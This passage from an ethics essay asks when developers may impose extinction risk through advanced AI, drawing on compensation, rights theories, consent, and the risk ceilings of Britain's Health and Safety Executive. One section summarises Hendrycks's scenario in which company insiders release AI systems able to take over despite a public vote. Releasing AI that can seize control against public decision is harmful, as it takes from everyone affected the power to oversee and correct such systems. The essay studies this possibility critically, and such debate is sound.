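Developers could pay people in advance instead. With γ = 2 and a year of life valued at six times annual consumption, a person would need 6.5% more consumption for the rest of their life to accept a 1% risk of death. The world's households consume very roughly $60 trillion a year, so compensating everyone would cost about $4 trillion a year.

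That figure is a willingness to accept, and choosing between it and willingness to pay is partly a choice about rights. Willingness to pay takes the danger as the starting point and measures what people would give up to escape it, as if developers were entitled to create it. Willingness to accept takes safety as the starting point and measures what developers would have to offer people to accept the danger. Analysts mostly use willingness to pay, which is easier to measure.

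Suppose an AI project has a 10% chance of killing everyone and otherwise doubles everyone's consumption. Everyone would refuse it, because doubling consumption raises yearly utility from 6 to 6.5, and a 90% chance of 6.5 is worth 5.85, less than the 6 they already have. They would want their consumption tripled to accept the risk. Yet the project appears to pass a cost-benefit test easily, since people would give up 38% of their consumption to avoid the risk and the expected gain is 90%.

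Willingness to accept gives the right answer here, but it lets a single person veto a project. If no payment would persuade that person to accept the risk, the total compensation is infinite and the project fails. With γ = 2, nobody would accept any amount of consumption for a risk of one in seven or more, and some people would refuse much smaller risks at any price.

### How slight a risk violates a right?

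Giving each person a veto over every risk imposed on them would rule out ordinary activities such as driving, which slightly raises the chance that a stranger dies. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff call this the problem of paralysis in their 2012 survey of the philosophy of imposed risk.

Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, approaches imposed risk from a theory of strong individual rights. He asks why society shouldn't let people do what they like to others as long as they pay for the damage. One of his answers is that if assault were legal at a price, everyone would fear it, including people who were never assaulted and so never received compensation. Some injuries are also impossible to compensate, and the person who causes an injury may be unable to pay.

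Paying afterwards also shortchanges the victim. Nozick distinguishes full compensation, which is barely enough to make someone glad the act happened, from market compensation, which is what they would have negotiated beforehand. Someone who is paid only afterwards has no chance to refuse, and so can't bargain for a share of the other side's profits.

Still, Nozick is willing to consider allowing an act without prior consent if the people affected are compensated, the act doesn't cause general fear, and getting consent is impossible or extremely costly. Asking eight billion people would be extremely costly. But he excludes cases in which the obstacle is that people would say no, so a developer that expects a refusal can't use the cost of asking as an excuse. Extinction also fails his other conditions, since nobody could compensate for it and many people fear it.

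To decide which risks are small enough to violate no one's rights, Nozick considers a cutoff based on expected harm, the probability multiplied by the size of the harm. But in the tradition he defends, stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. At a VSL of $10 million, a one-in-a-million risk of death has an expected cost of $10. Taking $10 from a stranger is theft, yet people routinely impose risks of that size on each other. The same calculation puts a 1% risk of extinction at $100,000 per person, so a cutoff high enough to allow it would allow almost anything.

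Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two solutions to the paralysis problem, which is that a right against risk would seem to forbid almost all ordinary activity. One sets a threshold below which a risk violates no right, and the other lets people infringe the right if they pay compensation. Holm finds serious practical problems with both, and thinks the paralysis problem seems to defeat a right against risk unless someone can justify a particular threshold. Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* (2012) tries to avoid paralysis by also counting the rights of the people who impose risks. A ban on driving would greatly restrict drivers' freedom in order to prevent a tiny danger. A ban on building one kind of AI system takes away much less freedom for each person it protects, though it may also deprive the public of large benefits.

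In John Oberdiek's account, imposing a risk on someone might wrong them even if nothing bad happens, because it takes away safe options they would otherwise have had, much as a hidden trap on one of several paths does. Someone who lives near a dangerous factory can at least move, but a danger to all of humanity leaves no safe option anywhere.

In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, Hayenhjelm argues that it is wrong to risk more harm than people could realistically repair. This helps explain why extinction seems worse than the same expected number of scattered deaths, from which a society can recover. Reparability can't be the full explanation, though, because a single fatal car crash is also beyond repair for the person who dies.

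### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, offers an alternative to adding up costs and benefits. He begins with a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who would then have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. Sending in the repairman causes 0.9 expected deaths, and releasing the gas causes 10. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to sacrifice one person's rights to reduce the number of expected deaths.

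Hansson therefore assumes that everyone has a right not to be endangered by others, and asks when other considerations can override it. If any larger benefit to anyone were enough, the right would mean nothing. Requiring each risk to benefit the person exposed to it would let a single pedestrian ban all the cars in Stockholm. Hansson instead judges the whole system of risks. You may endanger me by driving if I may do the same to you and we are both better off as a result. The exchange can also be indirect, as when I live near a factory that makes your medicine and you live near one that makes mine.

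Hansson's final rule allows people to impose a risk on someone only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that leaves her better off. He requires the system to be equitable because a society could expose its lower class to terrible working conditions and still leave them marginally better off than they would be on their own. He calls the rule a preliminary proposal and doesn't define "equitable".

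AI development fits this rule poorly today. Most people don't build frontier models, so they don't impose a similar risk on the companies in return. They could instead receive a share of the benefits, so under Hansson's rule, whether the risk is acceptable depends on how those benefits are distributed. In the earlier example where AI triples total consumption, the poor would accept a risk of up to 21% if everyone's consumption tripled, but no risk if the rich received the whole gain.

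But Hansson's rule doesn't prohibit AI. If Bostrom is right about longer lives and everyone would receive the treatment, a launch could be to almost everyone's advantage even at a substantial risk. The rule also doesn't require asking people whether they accept the risk. An analyst could decide that a gamble benefits a woman who has clearly refused it, so the rule protects her better from exploitation than from paternalism.

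### Surgery on eight billion patients

Bostrom's surgery analogy is persuasive in large part because the patient consents. A heart patient can ask about the odds, choose another surgeon, wait or refuse, and the person who risks dying is also the one who stands to benefit. Operating on someone who had refused would seriously wrong them, even if it raised their life expectancy.

The decision about when to launch advanced AI applies to everyone, so people can't each choose the risk they prefer. An 80-year-old with heart failure may want an immediate launch, while the parents of a healthy child may want to wait 20 years. If 90% of people agreed to a launch, it would still endanger 800 million people against their will, but letting those 800 million block it would deny a possible cure to the other 7.2 billion. Unanimous consent is impossible, and any decision will impose a risk or a loss on someone.

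Doctors operate without consent in emergencies, but only when the patient can't answer and delay would be dangerous. People can answer questions about AI, and governments could hold votes while developers are still building the system, so asking for consent wouldn't have to delay the launch.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines you in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a canal bridge begins to lift. The driver asks whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You say no. Häggström points out that this driver at least asked, whereas Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked few or none of the people whose lives he might be risking with GPT-5.

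The taxi analogy is also flawed, because five minutes is a trivial benefit. Häggström acknowledges that GPT-5 might do vastly more good than that, but he thinks the stakes and the unknown odds make the duty of restraint even stronger. Bostrom's analogy better reflects what people stand to gain from superintelligence, while Häggström's better reflects how little say they have.

### Causing deaths and allowing them

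Bostrom's strongest reply is that refusing to launch superintelligence doesn't keep anyone safe. Everyone alive today will eventually die without it, he remarks, so one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. On this view, a right not to be endangered by AI protects some people at the expense of others who are dying now.

The reply treats causing a death and failing to prevent one as equally bad. Most people think causing a death is worse, which is why they think a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor whose organs would save five patients. How much worse it is affects when a launch is worth the risk. A 5% risk of extinction is 400 million expected deaths, and about 62 million people die each year. If a successful launch immediately prevented all deaths, accepting that risk would have to bring the launch forward by six and a half years to break even on the number of deaths.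 If causing a death is ten times as bad as allowing one, it would have to bring the launch forward by 65 years.

One good reason not to apply the full factor of ten is that the visitor gets nothing from his own death, whereas people who bear the risk of AI might also benefit from AI. In that respect, a launch could be more like a vaccine that occasionally kills someone but makes every recipient safer on average. Few people think a doctor wrongs her patients by offering such a vaccine. But the comparison is imperfect, because vaccine makers measure the danger in trials and people can usually decline the vaccine.

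It is also unclear whether a ban on AI causes or only allows the deaths that AI would have prevented. A government that does no AI research fails to save people, but one that forbids others to do it is more like someone who stops a lifeboat from reaching a drowning swimmer, which is worse than not having a lifeboat. Stopping the boat can still be right if it would run over other swimmers on the way. So the distinction between causing and allowing death counts in favour of caution, but a government that bans AI can't use it to disclaim all responsibility for the deaths that AI would have prevented.

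### Who may impose the risk

Governments impose deadly risks on people who object, and mostly do so legitimately. They set speed limits at which thousands of people die, and they approve airports and chemical plants. An opponent of a new motorway can vote, take part in a public inquiry and go to court, but can't veto the project. Governments can also tax those who benefit and compensate those who lose out.

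A company that decides to launch a dangerous AI system offers none of this, and it profits if the gamble succeeds. Hansson notes that it matters morally whether I risk my own life or somebody else's to earn myself a fortune. Nozick points out that a railway may be as dangerous to a passer-by as a forced game of Russian roulette with enough empty chambers, yet society allows the railway because it is valuable. But some institution has to be entitled to make that judgement, and none exists for a risk to the whole world.

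Häggström agrees that individual informed consent, as doctors practise it, doesn't suit projects that affect everyone. He wants collective consent through elections in which AI risk is the central campaign issue and voters understand it well. This is a reasonable standard for a government's own citizens. But Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote would leave 96% of the people at risk without a say. Collective consent for extinction risk therefore needs some form of international agreement, and even that would bind minorities who voted against it.

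Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, thinks the beliefs of people inside AI companies make the lack of public control more dangerous. He criticizes utilitarianism, which adds up well-being no matter who has it. Utilitarians usually see extinction as a catastrophe because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Hendrycks worries that the well-being of a vast population of happy AIs could make up for those lives in the total, so that human extinction would no longer seem like a great loss.

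He imagines a case in which the public votes to keep humans in charge, but utilitarian employees at these companies release AI systems able to take over because they expect those systems to create a better future. He doesn't claim that anyone at the companies wants people to die out. He concludes that society shouldn't let a few people gamble with everyone's future, and he wants the US government to block utilitarian influence once AI can do most of the companies' research.

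Hendrycks offers thin evidence that this is likely. He cites one researcher, Andrew Critch, who guesses that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and another 5% because AI would be fitter to survive. Hendrycks also lists ties between AI companies and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, but these ties don't show what people would do in his scenario.

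In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter replied that effective altruists are almost obsessively worried about extinction, and that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control because AIs may have no well-being, or may suffer. Another pointed out that a misaligned AI wouldn't pursue anyone's well-being, so even someone who wanted happy AIs to replace people would first have to solve alignment. Hendrycks was also criticised for treating an unwelcome conclusion as proof that impartiality is wrong. Impartial concern for everyone would have required slave owners to free their slaves, which they would also have found unwelcome.

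These replies make his scenario less likely, but they don't answer his complaint about small groups gambling with everyone's lives. That complaint doesn't depend on utilitarianism, and applies equally to an executive who wants to get rich or one who accepts Bostrom's calculation, which gives no weight to future AIs. A rule that nobody may take such a risk without public authority would cover all of them without requiring the government to investigate anyone's philosophy.

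Hendrycks's own alternative, Eigenism, is a weak basis for that rule because it holds that people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. The people with the least say over AI are mostly distant strangers to those who build it, so Eigenism would have the builders care less about them than about their own friends. A right against imposed risk protects both groups equally. A commenter on the forum also objected that Eigenism seems to justify favouring one's own sex or race, and that the paper setting out the theory gives a family dog about 75% of the weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. Hendrycks denies that Eigenism supports racism.

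### Risk ceilings

A ceiling on risk is a compromise between giving everyone a veto and letting benefits justify anything. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, has used one for decades. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three regions:

- Above a yearly chance of death of 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, or 1 in 1,000 for a worker, the risk is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits.
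- Below 1 in a million, the regulator doesn't usually demand further precautions.
- In between, people may tolerate the risk for the sake of its benefits, but those responsible must make it as low as is reasonably practicable.

The public limit is ten times stricter than the workers' limit. It applies to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society", so it already assumes a public purpose.

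Existential risk from AI exceeds this limit under many of the estimates in use. The panel in the table is the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people. Each person's risk of death is therefore at least a tenth of that chance. The table spreads this risk over the roughly four years to 2030.

| Estimate | Yearly risk of death per person | Compared with the public limit |
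|---|---|---|
| 5% extinction risk over ten years | 1 in 200 | 50 times |
| 1% extinction risk over ten years | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times |
| Panel median, rapid AI progress | At least 1 in 4,000 | At least 2.5 times |
| Panel median, slow AI progress | At least 1 in 50,000 | At least a fifth |

The ceiling is also far stricter than the cutoffs from the economic models. Over ten years it allows a total risk of about 0.1%, compared with cutoffs in Jones's model with γ = 2 of 4.9% if AI does not extend lifespan and 29% if it halves mortality.

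HSE is stricter still about accidents that kill many people together. It proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, extended this to other accidents by lowering the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. Extending the same line to eight billion deaths gives a limit of 1 in 800 billion a year. Asteroids that might end civilisation strike about once in 700,000 years, which is about a million times more often than that limit allows. HSE says the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations. The extrapolated limit is too extreme to guide policy on AI.

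Below the ceiling, costs and benefits matter again, but the test deliberately favours safety. A company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and the withdrawn guidance mentions a cost-to-benefit ratio of up to ten. In the earlier example, a $1 billion rule had to lower the chance of every American dying by 1 in 3.4 million to break even. With a ratio of ten, a reduction of 1 in 34 million would be enough to require it.

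A legitimate public process can choose a ceiling on risk, as it chooses a voting age, even if a theory of rights cannot produce an exact threshold. The usual objection is that the number is arbitrary. HSE replies that its limits came out of long deliberation and negotiation. It based its limit for large accidents on the risk from industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers judged just tolerable after Parliament had discussed the reports. Pointing to this process answers Nozick and Holm better than deriving a number from first principles would.

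A more serious objection is that a ceiling on risk could block something that makes everyone safer. HSE puts the ordinary risk of death at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. An AI that halved this risk would reduce it by five times as much as a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of extinction would add. HSE describes its limits as guidelines and allows higher risks for exceptional reasons. Halving everyone's risk of death would surely be such a reason, but the developer would have to show that the benefit was real, not merely possible.

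A ceiling on AI risk would also have to cover the whole industry. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development as a whole. If each company applied that 2% separately to every new model, the chance of extinction would pass 50% after 35 releases. Under a shared limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, ten equally dangerous companies could each impose a risk of only 1 in 100,000 a year.

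Häggström would make developers prove that the risk is small before they deploy a system. For a drug or a machine part, showing with 95% confidence that the chance of failure is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Nobody can run even one trial of a launch that might kill everyone, so developers would need other evidence. Until they had it, a strict limit on risk would amount to a ban.
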